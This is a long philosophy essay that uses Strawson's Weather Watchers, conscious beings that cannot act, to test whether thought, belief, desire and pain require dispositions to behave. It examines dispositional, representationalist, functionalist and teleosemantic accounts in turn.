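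Whether someone wishes for a thing or desires it also seems to depend more on her beliefs than on how she feels about it. Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) compares a desire to a magnetic field, which doesn't disappear when the compass detecting it breaks. The comparison answers Döring and Eker's related claim that nobody can desire what she believes is already so, but it applies here too. Suppose a woman's son is missing at sea, and she thinks she might find him if she searched. At noon she hears that he has drowned, and at one o'clock that he may be alive. On Döring and Eker's view, her desire to have him back ended at noon and resumed at one. It is simpler to say that she wanted him back all along and for an hour saw no way of getting him.

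Milligan calls a desire *helpless* if we can do nothing to bring about what we want. A helpless desire is also *whimsical* if we don't value its object for its own sake and don't think it is part of what our lives need to go well. Wanting the sun to shine on some remote future date is normally both. Wanting a dead husband back is helpless but not whimsical, so it would be a mistake to dismiss all helpless desires as idle.

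Grief doesn't give Strawson a human example, though, because it nearly always disposes people to do something, even something futile. A widow may go on laying a place for her husband at the table. Milligan therefore looks to whimsical desires for ones without dispositions, and argues that these can be serious too. He imagines a man whose best friend has a theory that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man doesn't care about the planet, but he wants his friend to be right, so he wants the substance to be water. He can't do anything about it, and he may not even feel frustrated. One could object to human examples like this that the man would at least say what he hoped if asked. That objection doesn't apply to a Weather Watcher, whose longing for snow is as deep as grief but doesn't dispose her even to speak.

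Roughley agrees with Strawson that wanting is not a disposition to act, but rejects his alternative that wanting is tied more closely to pleasure and displeasure. Someone can want to empty a bin because it is her job, without expecting to enjoy it or minding that the bin is full. Döring and Eker similarly point out that a person can strongly want to attend a relative's funeral without being disposed to take any pleasure in it.

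Roughley then takes Strawson's thought experiment a step further. His *Disaffected Weather Watchers* can no longer feel pleasure or displeasure, but they still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. He thinks this is the core of wanting, an attitude one could express as "Let it be the case that it snows." He accepts that we might not ordinarily call this wanting. And if snow neither pleases such a creature nor leads it to do anything, it is hard to see what makes snow something it wants rather than just a kind of weather it classifies and tracks. These creatures are clearly thinking, though it is doubtful that they desire anything.

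### Whether thinking is itself an action

A Weather Watcher who compares today's clouds with yesterday's, keeps her attention on the horizon and concludes that hail is coming seems to be performing several mental acts. If all thinking involves such acts, nobody could think without being able to act mentally, and Strawson has described something impossible. If we allow Weather Watchers to perform these acts, they are agents after all.

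Suppose the Weather Watchers do perform mental acts. These acts still aren't outward behavior, so even active Weather Watchers never show what they think. But Strawson's reply to the first objection becomes weaker, because his rule excludes conditions that would turn a thing into an agent, and an active Weather Watcher is already an agent of a sort. If a surgeon put electrodes in her brain that raised a tone whenever she imagined snow, she might learn to use the tone to answer questions. A defender of the disposition claim could then say that she had been disposed to express her thoughts all along and had lacked only a way to do so.

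Strawson's passive Weather Watchers avoid this problem. Scientists might use electrodes to read a passive Weather Watcher's thoughts, much as Putnam's scientists decoded V-waves, but she couldn't use the electrodes herself, because she can't do anything on purpose. So the passive version is the better counterexample, if such a being can think.

Much human thinking is passive. Someone who sees a wet street usually concludes that it has rained without deciding to think about it. The dreamer who worries that she has missed her train didn't choose to worry. Strawson says that when he writes a sentence, he waits for the right words to come to him. He also describes putting a problem aside, going on holiday, and seeing on his return which of his assumptions was wrong.

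These examples all come from people who can also direct their thoughts. The person on holiday had presumably worked hard at the problem before leaving, so his case doesn't show that a mind could be passive all the time. A passive Weather Watcher could not decide to go through the possibilities one by one, or to come back to a question tomorrow, and it is doubtful whether she could deliberate at all. She could still remember yesterday's hail, notice that today's cloud looks the same and infer that more hail is coming, none of which seems to need a decision.

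The Weather Watcher's expectation of hail comes from her own memories and from what she sees, so it is her thought even if it simply arrives, as a voice would to a listener. Strawson makes a similar point in reply to the worry that people may be helpless passengers of the machinery in their heads. He says that we are that machinery, so its thoughts are ours even though we aren't conscious of how it produces them. If thinking required more control than the Weather Watcher has, many ordinary human thoughts would not count as thinking.

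### From imagining them to their being possible

Many people will find the Weather Watchers believable because they can imagine being one, standing in a field, feeling the cold and hoping for snow. But they may be imagining a human stuck in a field, who would still be inclined to shiver or look up. Nobody can imagine lacking a disposition from the inside, because lacking one doesn't feel like anything. Imagining being a Weather Watcher therefore supports the idea that Weather Watchers have experiences, but not the idea that they lack dispositions to behave.

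A story can also seem to make sense and still be impossible. We can imagine a mathematician announcing that she has found the largest prime number, but there is no largest prime. Someone who thinks that belief partly consists of a disposition to act will say that Strawson's story contradicts itself in a similar way.

The two stories differ in what it takes to refute them. Euclid used premises that everyone accepts to prove that there is no largest prime. To derive a contradiction from the description of the Weather Watchers, one apparently has to assume that thought requires a disposition to behave, which is the point in dispute. But Strawson also makes an assumption. He defines a mental being as one that has experiences or is currently capable of having them, so a Weather Watcher qualifies whatever it does. He says that he is expounding an intuition, not giving an argument, so his opponents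 are free not to share it.

The actual cases offer better support, because they take us most of the way to a Weather Watcher in small steps, from Smith under curare to the German patient and then to the children who had hardly ever moved. A person who had never moved at all, and who also lacked the parts of the brain that plan movement, would be close to a Weather Watcher.

The evidence doesn't cover the last two changes, and small changes can add up to a large one. Planning movement may also be part of some human thinking, such as imagining a game of tennis, so a person who couldn't plan movements might not be able to imagine playing. But that would be a fact about human brains, and it would give us no reason to think that a differently built creature couldn't watch the sky and expect hail.

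The example does not count against the claim that the laws of nature tie thinking to behavior. Natural selection favors brains that help animals survive and reproduce, and a Weather Watcher's thoughts would not help it do either. If Weather Watchers descended from animals that moved, and kept their minds after they took root, the history of their thoughts would involve behavior, and a supporter of the kind claim could use that history to explain why they count as thinkers. They would be a counterexample to that claim too only if they came about in some other way, such as by an extraordinary accident.

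### Thinking without wanting

Much of this debate is about whether Weather Watchers want anything, and it doesn't question whether they think. If Döring and Eker are right, Wendy only wishes for snow, but she still believes that hail is coming. Roughley argues that wanting depends on believing, since a creature can't have the attitude that something is to be so without some conception of things being so. He adds that believing arguably doesn't depend on wanting.

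We can therefore imagine a Weather Watcher who doesn't care about the weather. She sees the gray cloud, remembers yesterday's hail and concludes that there will be more, but she doesn't care whether she is right. Döring and Eker could say that Wendy would imagine snow if she were able to act, because she wants snow. Their method of finding hidden dispositions doesn't work on this Weather Watcher, because she wants nothing and so there is nothing she would do if she were able to act. She is a better counterexample than Wendy to the claim that thinking requires a disposition to behave, though she can't show anything about desire.

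One could object, in line with Schlosser's view of belief, that she has no beliefs because she has no desires. But a belief's connections with desires could hold even if she has no desires now. If she came to want snow, her belief that hail was on the way would disappoint her. Others would object that her thoughts have no content, because she never deals with the hail they are supposed to be about.

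It is also harder to say what a Weather Watcher believes when she isn't thinking about anything. Many philosophers would explain a sleeping person's beliefs by what he is disposed to say and do. Strawson compares a sleeper's brain to a compact disc of a Beethoven quartet. The disc makes no music on the shelf, but we call it a disc of that quartet because of what we hear when we play it. In his view, nothing in a sleeper's brain is in itself about water either, and we truly say that he believes water is wet because of the conscious thoughts his brain can produce. In the same way, a sleeping Weather Watcher could believe that gray clouds bring hail, since she would expect hail if she woke up under one.

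## Inner dispositions: whether effects within the mind are enough

A Weather Watcher's expectation of hail never changes what she does, but it can lead her to other conclusions, and it will leave her surprised if only drizzle falls. So someone who gives up the disposition claim might still hold a weaker version, that a thought need not dispose anyone to speak or move but must be disposed to affect the thinker's other thoughts and feelings. Strictly, this is a version of the no-behavior view, because effects within a mind are not outward behavior. But it keeps the disposition claim's main idea, that a state counts as a thought because of what it tends to do. It therefore rules out a thought that could have no effects, even in the mind that had it.

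### Believing there is beer in the fridge

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares beliefs to personality traits. A hot-tempered man tends to get angry at small provocations and cool off slowly, and being hot-tempered is just fitting this pattern well enough. Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something is also fitting a pattern. Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge, is disposed to say so, go to the fridge when he wants a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest. He would feel surprised if he found the fridge empty, which is a disposition to have an experience. He is also ready to conclude that there is beer in the house, which Schwitzgebel calls a *cognitive* disposition because it leads to another mental state.

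No single disposition in the cluster is necessary or sufficient for the belief, and each holds only if other things are equal. Joe may be too stingy to mention the beer, or a gunman may be forcing him to keep quiet. Either would excuse his silence, so it wouldn't count against his having the belief.

The account also allows for people who partly believe something. In one example, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, but she is suspicious when he slouches home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel holds that once we have described all these dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

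### What a Weather Watcher keeps

The table compares Joe with a Weather Watcher who believes that hail is coming.

| Joe's disposition | Kind | The Weather Watcher's counterpart | Does she have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To say there is beer in the fridge | Behavioral | To say that hail is coming | No |
| To go to the fridge if he wants a beer | Behavioral | To take cover if she dislikes hail | No |
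| To offer a guest a beer | Behavioral | To warn her neighbors | No |
| To search anxiously if the beer seems to have gone | Mixed | To search the sky anxiously if no hail comes | Only the anxiety |
| To say silently "There's beer in my fridge" | Experiential | To say silently "Hail is coming" | Yes, if she has a language and the words simply come to her |
| To feel surprise if the fridge is empty | Experiential | To feel surprise if it only drizzles | Yes |
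| To conclude that there is beer in the house | Cognitive | To conclude that something will fall from the cloud | Yes |

Schwitzgebel says that Weather Watchers are believers because they keep the experiential and cognitive dispositions, and that their incapacity excuses the missing behavior. The excuse is less convincing than the rest of his answer. Joe's excuse works because he will talk about the beer once the gunman leaves. A Weather Watcher would never behave like a believer unless someone rebuilt her. By Strawson's rule about what can trigger a disposition, she therefore has no behavioral disposition for her incapacity to block.

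Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, suggests a better way to treat Weather Watchers. When we say a dog believes there is a bone by the tree, we ignore the parts of the pattern of dispositions that involve talking, since nobody expects a dog to talk. We might even use separate patterns for animals. We could likewise leave behavior out of the pattern for Weather Watchers, and their inner dispositions would have to be enough for belief.

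It isn't obvious that effects within the mind are enough. The philosophers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that cognitive dispositions lead to mental states that are, on Schwitzgebel's view, also dispositions to act and feel. For example, the Weather Watcher's conclusion that something will fall from the cloud is another belief, and it has no behavioral part either. If we follow such dispositions from one state to the next, the only things we reach that aren't further dispositions are her experiences.

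Schwitzgebel can accept this, because Weather Watchers are conscious. But suppose a similar creature had no experiences. It would have only tendencies to pass from one state to another, and nothing in his account would make any of these states a belief about hail. A functionalist can also appeal to a state's typical causes, which are part of its *functional role* along with its effects. Gray clouds and remembered hail could help to make a state an expectation of hail, whether or not the creature was conscious. Schwitzgebel thinks we can say what a belief is without mentioning what usually causes it.

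### Dispositions or stored representations

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject dispositional theories altogether. They defend *representationalism*, the view that to believe something is to have a representation of it, perhaps like a sentence, stored in the mind and ready for use in reasoning. They argue that this view explains things that a list of dispositions can only describe. For example, people sort a deck of cards faster and more accurately when asked to pick out the spades and clubs than when asked to pick out the cards that are not diamonds and not hearts. Both instructions call for the same pile, so the difference seems to come from how people represent the task.

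Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, in which people did a very dull task and then agreed to tell others that it was fun. Some got $20 and others got $1, and the people who got $1 later said they had liked the task more. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie but $1 did not. The people who got $1 could go on thinking of themselves as decent only if they hadn't lied, so they came to believe that the task had been fun. In this explanation, beliefs act on one another, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum doubt that mere dispositions could do that.

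Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, replies with an example about aliens who act, feel and draw conclusions exactly as people do when they believe there is beer in the fridge. We would count them as believers without knowing anything about their internal workings. He accepts that stored representations might explain why humans have these dispositions, but he thinks the belief consists in the dispositions.

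He also poses a dilemma for representationalists. If having a stored representation just means having the right dispositions, they agree with him. If it means something more specific about how the mind is built, they are making a risky guess. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that this guess raises questions that have no answers. When Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, a representationalist has to say exactly which representation moved her: that there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, or that there are at least three bottles.

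The experiments are good evidence that something structured underlies people's beliefs, but they don't show that a belief is this structure rather than the pattern it produces. Schwitzgebel is less sure on this point than his example of the aliens suggests. In an earlier post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he said he would abandon his view if scientists ever found the structure a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school.

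Another of his examples bears more directly on inner effects. A brain scanner finds a stored sentence in Andi's head that means giraffes are born six feet tall. But if asked, she would say they are probably born no more than three feet tall, and she would be surprised to hear otherwise. The stored sentence has no influence on what she says, feels or concludes. It seems clear that Andi doesn't believe giraffes are born six feet tall, and a representationalist can agree. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a representation is a belief only if it follows certain laws about how people form, store and change beliefs, so they too require a belief to have some effects on the mind.

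### Beliefs that no particular behavior goes with

*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) makes a different objection, that what a person does because of one belief depends on everything else she believes and wants. Socrates believed that his cup contained hemlock, and he drank it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge may throw it out because she disapproves of alcohol.

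Moore and Botterill think philosophers overlook this because they choose examples where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as to stay dry when it rains. A woman who believes it is 6:30 a.m. may go back to sleep or leap out of bed, depending on whether she has a train to catch. The belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena leads to almost no behavior, except perhaps in a quiz. They conclude that beliefs are information people can use in endless ways, and that most beliefs have no typical pattern of dispositions.

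Schwitzgebel can partly answer the objection, because the dispositions in his account come with conditions such as "if he wants a beer". But for the belief about the time, the list of conditions would never end. His better answer is that the cluster also includes cognitive dispositions. Nearly anyone who believes that Napoleon died on St. Helena is ready to conclude that he didn't die in Paris, whatever she wants. The objection is therefore strongest against the behavioral dispositions, which are the ones a Weather Watcher lacks. Moore and Botterill also require effects, since they say that a representation is a belief only if it has the right sort of influence on behavior, thought and feeling.

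### Inner speech and mental images

Schlosser, who showed how behaviorists could avoid defining mental states in a circle, argues that they still can't explain inner speech. Behaviorists recognize only dispositions and the outward behavior that manifests them. When the paralyzed woman says "carry the one" to herself while adding, her inner speech happens at a particular moment, so it is not a disposition. It seems to manifest her knowledge of addition, but it is not outward behavior either. The same is true when she pictures her kitchen.

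Some philosophers who want to do without mental representations say that picturing a kitchen is re-enacting the experience of seeing it. Schlosser argues that the re-enactment can't be another case of seeing the kitchen, because the kitchen isn't there. He concludes that inner speech and mental images must be representations.

He makes a related point about plans. A woman may intend to move to another town before she has any idea how, and at that stage her intention doesn't dispose her to any particular behavior. One could reply that it already disposes her to think about where to go and what it would cost. But a behaviorist can't appeal to these effects, because they are inner.

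Schlosser's argument works against anyone who counts only outward behavior as a manifestation. Schwitzgebel avoids it because he counts silent speech among the experiences that can manifest a belief. The argument also doesn't quite prove that inner speech is representation. It shows that a theory of mind has to include inner events, and conscious experiences may qualify even if they aren't representations.

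Schwitzgebel doesn't count every sentence in someone's head as a thought. A student may say a line of Kant to herself with a feeling of approval but little understanding. If she isn't disposed, even briefly, to draw any conclusions from it or to object when someone denies it, he says she has only the *wraith* of a judgment. On this view, passing thoughts need inner dispositions just as lasting beliefs do.

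### Sam's pain

If inner dispositions are necessary for a mental state, removing them should end it. In 1994 Michael Antony described a case meant to show that conscious experience, at least, would continue without them. Bartlett retells the case in *Against the necessity of functional roles for conscious experience* and tries to complete Antony's argument.

Sam starts to feel pain when a region of his brain becomes active. This region sends a signal to another one, which would plan how to get aspirin, but a device disables the planning region before the signal arrives. According to a functionalist, Sam's brain activity was pain partly because it was disposed to start such a plan, and it has now lost that disposition. Antony found it incredible that, as this view implies, Sam's pain would stop even though the pain region is as active as before and the device affected only a part of his brain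 that wasn't doing anything.

Real brains have no single region for pain or for planning, but the argument needs only two sets of regions that a device could affect separately. If losing one effect isn't enough to end the pain, we can suppose the device disables as many other idle regions as the functionalist chooses.

A functionalist might reply that the activity in Sam's pain region is still disposed to start a plan, and that the damage only masks this disposition, as bubble wrap masks a vase's fragility. Antony answered that this makes functional roles far too easy to have. The temperature of his coffee cup would also start a plan if someone connected the cup to the right equipment, so on this view it could be pain.

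Functionalists usually avoid this result by using Sydney Shoemaker's distinction between core and total realizers. The *core realizer* of Sam's pain is the activity in the pain region. The *total realizer* is that activity together with everything else that gives it the role of pain, including a planning region that is ready to respond. A coffee cup has no total realizer for pain, but Sam also lacks one after the device has acted.

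One could object that the cup differs from the brain region because only the region evolved to work with the rest of the brain. Bartlett notes that Sam's brain activity could keep its role under a theory that defines functional roles by their biological purpose. But such a theory seems to imply that the region would still produce pain if someone removed it, put it in a jar and stimulated it, which most functionalists would reject.

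### Bartlett's principle

Antony relied on the intuition that interfering with idle parts of a brain can't change what its owner is feeling at that moment. Bartlett shares the intuition but thinks a functionalist can fairly reject it. If pain consists partly in a relation to the planning region, that region matters even when it is idle. He therefore argues from a different principle:

If a person is attending to an experience, any change in that experience will immediately change what she is disposed to think, feel or do.

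Bartlett then adds that Sam is grimacing with pain and that the planning region plays no part in producing the grimace. He compares this to a car. Pressing the brake pedal slows the wheels and turns on the tail-lights, but the wheels don't help to turn on the lights, which would still come on if the wheels were missing. The argument runs:

1. Disabling the planning region cannot immediately stop Sam's grimace.
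2. Ending his pain would very likely stop his grimace immediately.
3. So disabling the planning region cannot end his pain.
4. So Sam is still in pain.

Step 3 should read "very probably does not" instead of "cannot", because step 2 is only about what is likely. Even the weaker claim would be a serious problem for functionalists.

Functionalists could say that some other state, which Bartlett calls "schmain", takes over from pain and keeps Sam grimacing. He thinks this is a very bold prediction. If pain and schmain felt different, Sam should be able to react differently to them, perhaps by saying that the pain had gone. Functionalists must claim that hundreds of people could undergo the same procedure and all keep grimacing and complaining, although none was still in pain. They must also make a similar claim about other kinds of experience.

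The best functionalist reply starts from Bartlett's own comparison. A car without wheels isn't braking, yet its tail-lights stay on, because they depend only on the pedal. Sam's grimace may likewise depend only on the core realizer, which the device leaves alone. In ordinary life, pain and the grimace both stop when the core realizer stops. That is the evidence for step 2, but it gives little support for any conclusion about a case where the core realizer continues and something else changes. Sam's dispositions also change, because he is no longer disposed to plan. The functionalist can say that losing this disposition is part of what it is for his pain to end.

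This reply is consistent, but it is hard to believe about pain. It implies that the device could end Sam's toothache without his noticing, even while he was paying close attention to how much his tooth hurt. Whether a car is braking can depend on parts that its brake lights don't respond to, but it is very odd to suppose that a toothache could similarly end with no change in what Sam notices.

Bartlett's argument has another weakness. It works only while Sam is attending to the pain and the pain still has some evident effect, such as the grimace. It may show that no particular effect is necessary for pain, but not that pain can exist without any effects at all. So a functionalist could adopt the structure of Schwitzgebel's account of belief, in which no single disposition is necessary but a believer must have enough of them.

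To show that pain needs no inner effects at all, we would need Antony's intuition about idle parts or another argument. Colin McGinn's *Consciousness, Paralysis, and Functionalism* suggests that damage could cut pain off from its effects in the mind, just as a spinal cord injury cuts the brain off from the muscles. He also argues that pain can't be its effects, because they come after it. That is a good reason not to identify pain with its actual effects, but a disposition to produce those effects can exist at the same time as the pain.

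Part of the disagreement is about what the word "pain" refers to. Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, says that functionalists identify consciousness with a role, and physicalists identify it with whatever implements that role. If pain is the activity that normally plays the role, it could continue in Sam after it stopped playing that role, much as a belief could survive on Armstrong's view of dispositions.

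### From pain to thinking

Even if Sam is still in pain, it doesn't follow that a belief could survive the loss of all its inner effects. Bartlett's principle is about experiences a person is attending to, and most beliefs aren't experiences of that kind. A man could forget where Napoleon died without noticing any change. Antony's intuition doesn't support the survival of the belief either, because it contrasts active parts of the brain with idle ones, and the record of a belief is idle most of the time. If the man's brain still held the record but it could no longer affect anything he thought or felt, it would be like the sentence in Andi's head. So the inner-effects requirement is much more plausible for belief than for pain.

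Reasoning needs more than dispositions, because it consists partly of one thought leading to another. Suppose the woman adding a column of figures has just worked out that seven and five make twelve, and the device then disables the part of her brain that would carry the one. She may still have the number twelve in mind, as Sam may still have his pain. But she is no longer adding, and she would not have been adding at all if none of her thoughts had helped produce the next.

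The last thought in a piece of reasoning is different, because it may never affect anything. A man might work out that the total is 42 and die at that moment. Suppose that, just before he finished, the device had also disabled every idle part of his brain that the conclusion could have affected. He would still have worked out the answer from the figures, so it is natural to say that he thought the total was 42. Schwitzgebel might call this a wraith, but unlike the student who repeats a line of Kant, the man understood the figures and used them to get the answer.

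If that is right, a single thought can lack even the disposition to affect the rest of the mind, provided it came about in the right way. But if a thinker reasons, at least some of its thoughts must be disposed to affect others. A creature whose thoughts never influenced one another could have at most a series of unconnected thoughts and could never work anything out.

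## Content: arguments that thoughts get their meaning from action

The best argument for a behavioral requirement is that thoughts get their *content* (what they represent as being so) from action. Suppose that one state in a Weather Watcher's brain regularly leads to a second, and the second to a third. If the third is an expectation of hail, something must make it about hail rather than about snow or nothing at all. If content comes from action, a state with no link to action would not be a thought about anything.

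Philosophers have described this link in several ways, which have different consequences for an adult paralyzed by a stroke yesterday, a person with a normal brain who has never moved, and a Weather Watcher.

### Beliefs that make actions succeed

In 1927 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar because earlier ones disagreed with it. Refusing is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that we might call such behavior a belief that they are poisonous. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, explains how J. T. Whyte turned this remark into a theory of all beliefs. The argument is roughly this:

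1. A belief combines with desires to cause actions.
2. The belief's content is whatever condition would guarantee that those actions fulfill the desires.
3. A state that would cause no actions has no such condition.
4. So a state that would cause no actions is not a belief.

For example, a man who wants a cookie and believes there are some in the cupboard will go to the cupboard. He will get a cookie if there are some in the cupboard, which is what he believes.

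But he also relies on other beliefs, such as that the cupboard is in the kitchen, and if one of those is false he may fail even though the cookies are where he thinks they are. Defenders of the theory reply that each belief contributes to many actions, so we can work out its content from all of them together, as we solve several equations for several unknowns.

This doesn't help if all his beliefs are true but, unknown to him, the cupboard is locked. Whyte answered that the man also falsely believes nothing will get in his way. Nanay doubts that people have such a belief whenever they act. They often try things without being sure they will succeed, and need only lack the belief that something will stop them. If we instead define the extra belief as whatever must be true for the action to succeed, the theory is true by definition and explains nothing.

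Nanay applies Ramsey's idea only to mental states that directly guide movement, such as the one that directs a hand toward a cup, and he doesn't count these as beliefs. Ramsey himself didn't apply it to beliefs that people express in words. These narrower versions may well be right, but they don't explain where an expectation of hail gets its content, so they can't show that such an expectation needs a link to action.

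Whyte's version does imply a requirement, but only about what a belief *would* cause. The newly paralyzed adult would go to the cupboard if her nerves worked. The same may be true of the person who has never moved, if her brain can turn beliefs and desires into commands. A Weather Watcher's brain can't do this, so the theory implies that she has no beliefs.

### Belief and desire as a pair

Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together in *Inquiry* (1984). Roughly:

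A person desires *p* if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring *p* about if her beliefs were true.

A person believes *p* if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if *p* and her other beliefs were true.

The argument for a behavioral requirement has two premises. The first is that beliefs and desires are the states that together explain why people do what they do. The second is that having these states is just having the dispositions cited in such explanations. If both premises are true, a creature with no dispositions to act has no beliefs or desires.

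Stalnaker himself saw that the second premise was too strong. A woman's taking an umbrella makes sense if she wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep rain off, but it makes equally good sense if she wants to get wet and believes that umbrellas soak people. Adding more behavior doesn't help, because we can always adjust the beliefs to fit different desires. Stalnaker therefore added a causal requirement that, under good conditions, a person believes *p* because *p* is true.

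Stalnaker's account implies much the same about these cases as Whyte's. The newly paralyzed adult can keep her dispositions to act in her brain, and the person who has never moved may have them too. A Weather Watcher lacks them, although gray clouds and falling hail cause her beliefs in the way Stalnaker requires. He admits that action can't fix content without causes, so he needs a separate reason to think that causes alone aren't enough.

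### What a state is for

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan based content on biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood, because earlier hearts survived and spread by pumping blood. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function. Applied to thought, the idea gives this argument:

1. A state has content only if it can misrepresent things.
2. It can misrepresent things only if it has a function that it can fail to perform.
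3. It has such a function only because earlier states of its type, or the mechanisms that produced them, had useful effects.
4. The useful effects of thoughts are effects on behavior.
5. So thoughts get their content from what earlier thoughts did for behavior.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates step 1 with the belief that today is sunny. A state counts as that belief only if having it on a cloudy day would be a mistake.

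In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau uses monkeys' alarm calls to explain the role of behavior in meaning. The monkeys run up into the trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. The first call means that there is a leopard, because running up into a tree helps a monkey survive when there is one. The call's content depends on what the hearer does, not on what causes the caller to make it. Inside one animal, perception can play the part of the caller, and the systems that control movement can play the hearer.

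This argument supports the kind claim, because the individual itself needs no disposition to act. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* points out that a device may have a function it can't perform. The person who has never moved can therefore have beliefs, because her brain inherited its functions from ancestors who acted on their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar theory of desire, on which a desire has the function of producing actions even if it doesn't dispose anyone to act.

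Step 4 is the weakest premise. A trait must have useful effects to be favored by natural selection, but those effects don't have to be behavior. Suppose that when a rooted creature expected frost, its body released sugar into its sap, which kept it from freezing. The expectation would then have a function, although an observer could see its effect only by looking inside the creature. Strawson's Weather Watchers get no such benefit from their thoughts, so on Millikan's theory, their thoughts have content only if their ancestors' thoughts were useful in some way.

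The theory also excludes some creatures that behave normally. Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of him, which walks home and starts talking to his friends. This Swampman has no history of selection, so by Millikan's theory it has no thoughts, at least at first. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to doubt that a thinker needs the right history.

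### Understanding that shows in use

Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher of language and logic, began from how people understand one another:

1. The meaning of a sentence is something that speakers can teach and share.
2. If part of a person's understanding could never show in her use of language, nobody could teach her that part or know whether she shared it.
3. So her understanding must be capable of showing fully in her use.

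Shahmir and HosseinKhani (2018), in *The Manifestation Challenge*, describe how Dummett, and later Crispin Wright, used the requirement against *semantic realism*, which holds that a statement can be true even if nobody could ever find out. Dummett's main concern was this view, rather than whether paralyzed people think. One of his examples was "Jones was brave", said of a dead man who had never been in danger. A realist may insist that Jones was either brave or not. Dummett asked how anyone could show that they understood what it would be for the statement to be true if no evidence could ever bear on it.

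John McDowell replied that people show their understanding simply by talking to others who know the language and can hear what they mean. This makes the requirement much easier to meet, but meeting it still takes speech.

The newly paralyzed adult meets this requirement if being "capable" of showing her understanding includes what she could do if her nerves recovered. The person who has never moved is a harder case. She might have listened to people talking for years, but no one could have corrected her. If someone gave her electrodes and she answered questions sensibly, we would naturally say she had understood all along, but Dummett's premises don't settle whether she was capable of showing it before then.

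A Weather Watcher need not understand any public language, so the argument applies to her only with another premise. Dummett offered one in *Origins of Analytical Philosophy*. He allowed creatures without language only "proto-thoughts", which they can't separate from what they are doing at the time, so a creature that does nothing would not have even these. But this premise, like Davidson's argument about language, needs its own defense. Step 2 doesn't provide one, because it concerns what other people could teach or find out. Two Weather Watchers could each expect hail even though they could never check that they meant the same thing by anything.

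### Seeing as a bodily skill

A Weather Watcher's thoughts about clouds seem to get much of their content from seeing clouds. If seeing requires a capacity for movement, which she lacks, her thoughts may have no content.

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) compare the brain to engineers steering an underwater vessel whose control cables have been scrambled. The engineers no longer know which lights and dials belong to which sensors, but they can work it out by pressing buttons and watching what changes. O'Regan and Noë argue that, similarly, nothing in a nerve signal marks it as coming from the eyes, and that an experience is visual because of the way signals change with movement. For example, blinking interrupts what we see but not what we hear.

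They explain seeing an object's shape similarly. A round coin looks elliptical when it tilts, and they identify its visible shape with all the changes it would undergo if it moved relative to us or we moved relative to it. We see a tomato as a whole, though only its front is visible, because we implicitly know how the view would change if we walked around it. The argument for a behavioral requirement is then:

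1. To see something as a solid object is to know how its appearance would change with movement.
2. Only a creature with bodily skills can have this knowledge.
3. Thoughts about objects depend on seeing or otherwise perceiving objects in this way.
4. So only a creature with bodily skills can think about objects.

Aizawa (2010), in *Consciousness*, objects that people who are awake but completely paralyzed by drugs, such as Scott Smith, still have experiences. Noë has replied that he and O'Regan never thought seeing required movement, only implicit knowledge of how things would look if one moved. Aizawa finds passages in which Noë seems to claim more, and notes that Noë treated paralysis as if it were quadriplegia, which usually leaves a person able to move her eyes. The view that seeing requires only implicit knowledge survives the objection, because a newly paralyzed adult still knows how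 a tomato would look from the other side.

Even this view needs evidence that the knowledge is part of seeing and not just an influence on it. Noë cites goggles that swap left and right, which he says briefly leave wearers unable to see properly because movement no longer has its usual effects. Prinz (2006), in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, answers that wearers never report being blind and see well enough to correct a bad throw on the next try. He adds that watching a speaker's lips can change which sound we hear, but nobody concludes that hearing is partly made of seeing. Similarly, skill in moving could change what people see without being part of seeing. *Experiential blindness revisited* (2010) concedes that such objections expose limits in Noë's theory but defends a close dependence between perception and action.

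Step 2 is doubtful even if seeing involves this knowledge. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Action in Perception* explains that seeing a tomato also involves knowing what would happen if the tomato moved. A person who had never moved could learn this by watching things turn and by being carried through rooms. A Weather Watcher could learn it from clouds that drift, grow and pass behind one another. In *Precis of Action in Perception* (2006), Noë says that perceptual experience gets its content from bodily skills, which would mean that a Weather Watcher's experience has no such content. But if he is right about the tomato, she could acquire most of the same knowledge without those skills.

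### Lewis's madman

Millikan's theory relies on ancestors. David Lewis instead relied on the other members of a creature's population. In "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980), he imagined a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. Lewis also imagined a Martian whose pain has the usual causes and effects but whose body works by hydraulics. He wanted a theory on which both are in pain, and proposed this:

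*X* is in pain if and only if *X* is in a state that plays the causal role of pain in the population appropriate to *X*.

The madman is in pain because his state is the one that makes most human beings groan and pull away, and the Martian is in pain because his state does the same in Martians. Lewis gave weight to four things in choosing the population: that it is ours, since "pain" is our word; that it includes the individual in question; that this individual isn't an exception in it; and that it is a natural kind, such as a species.

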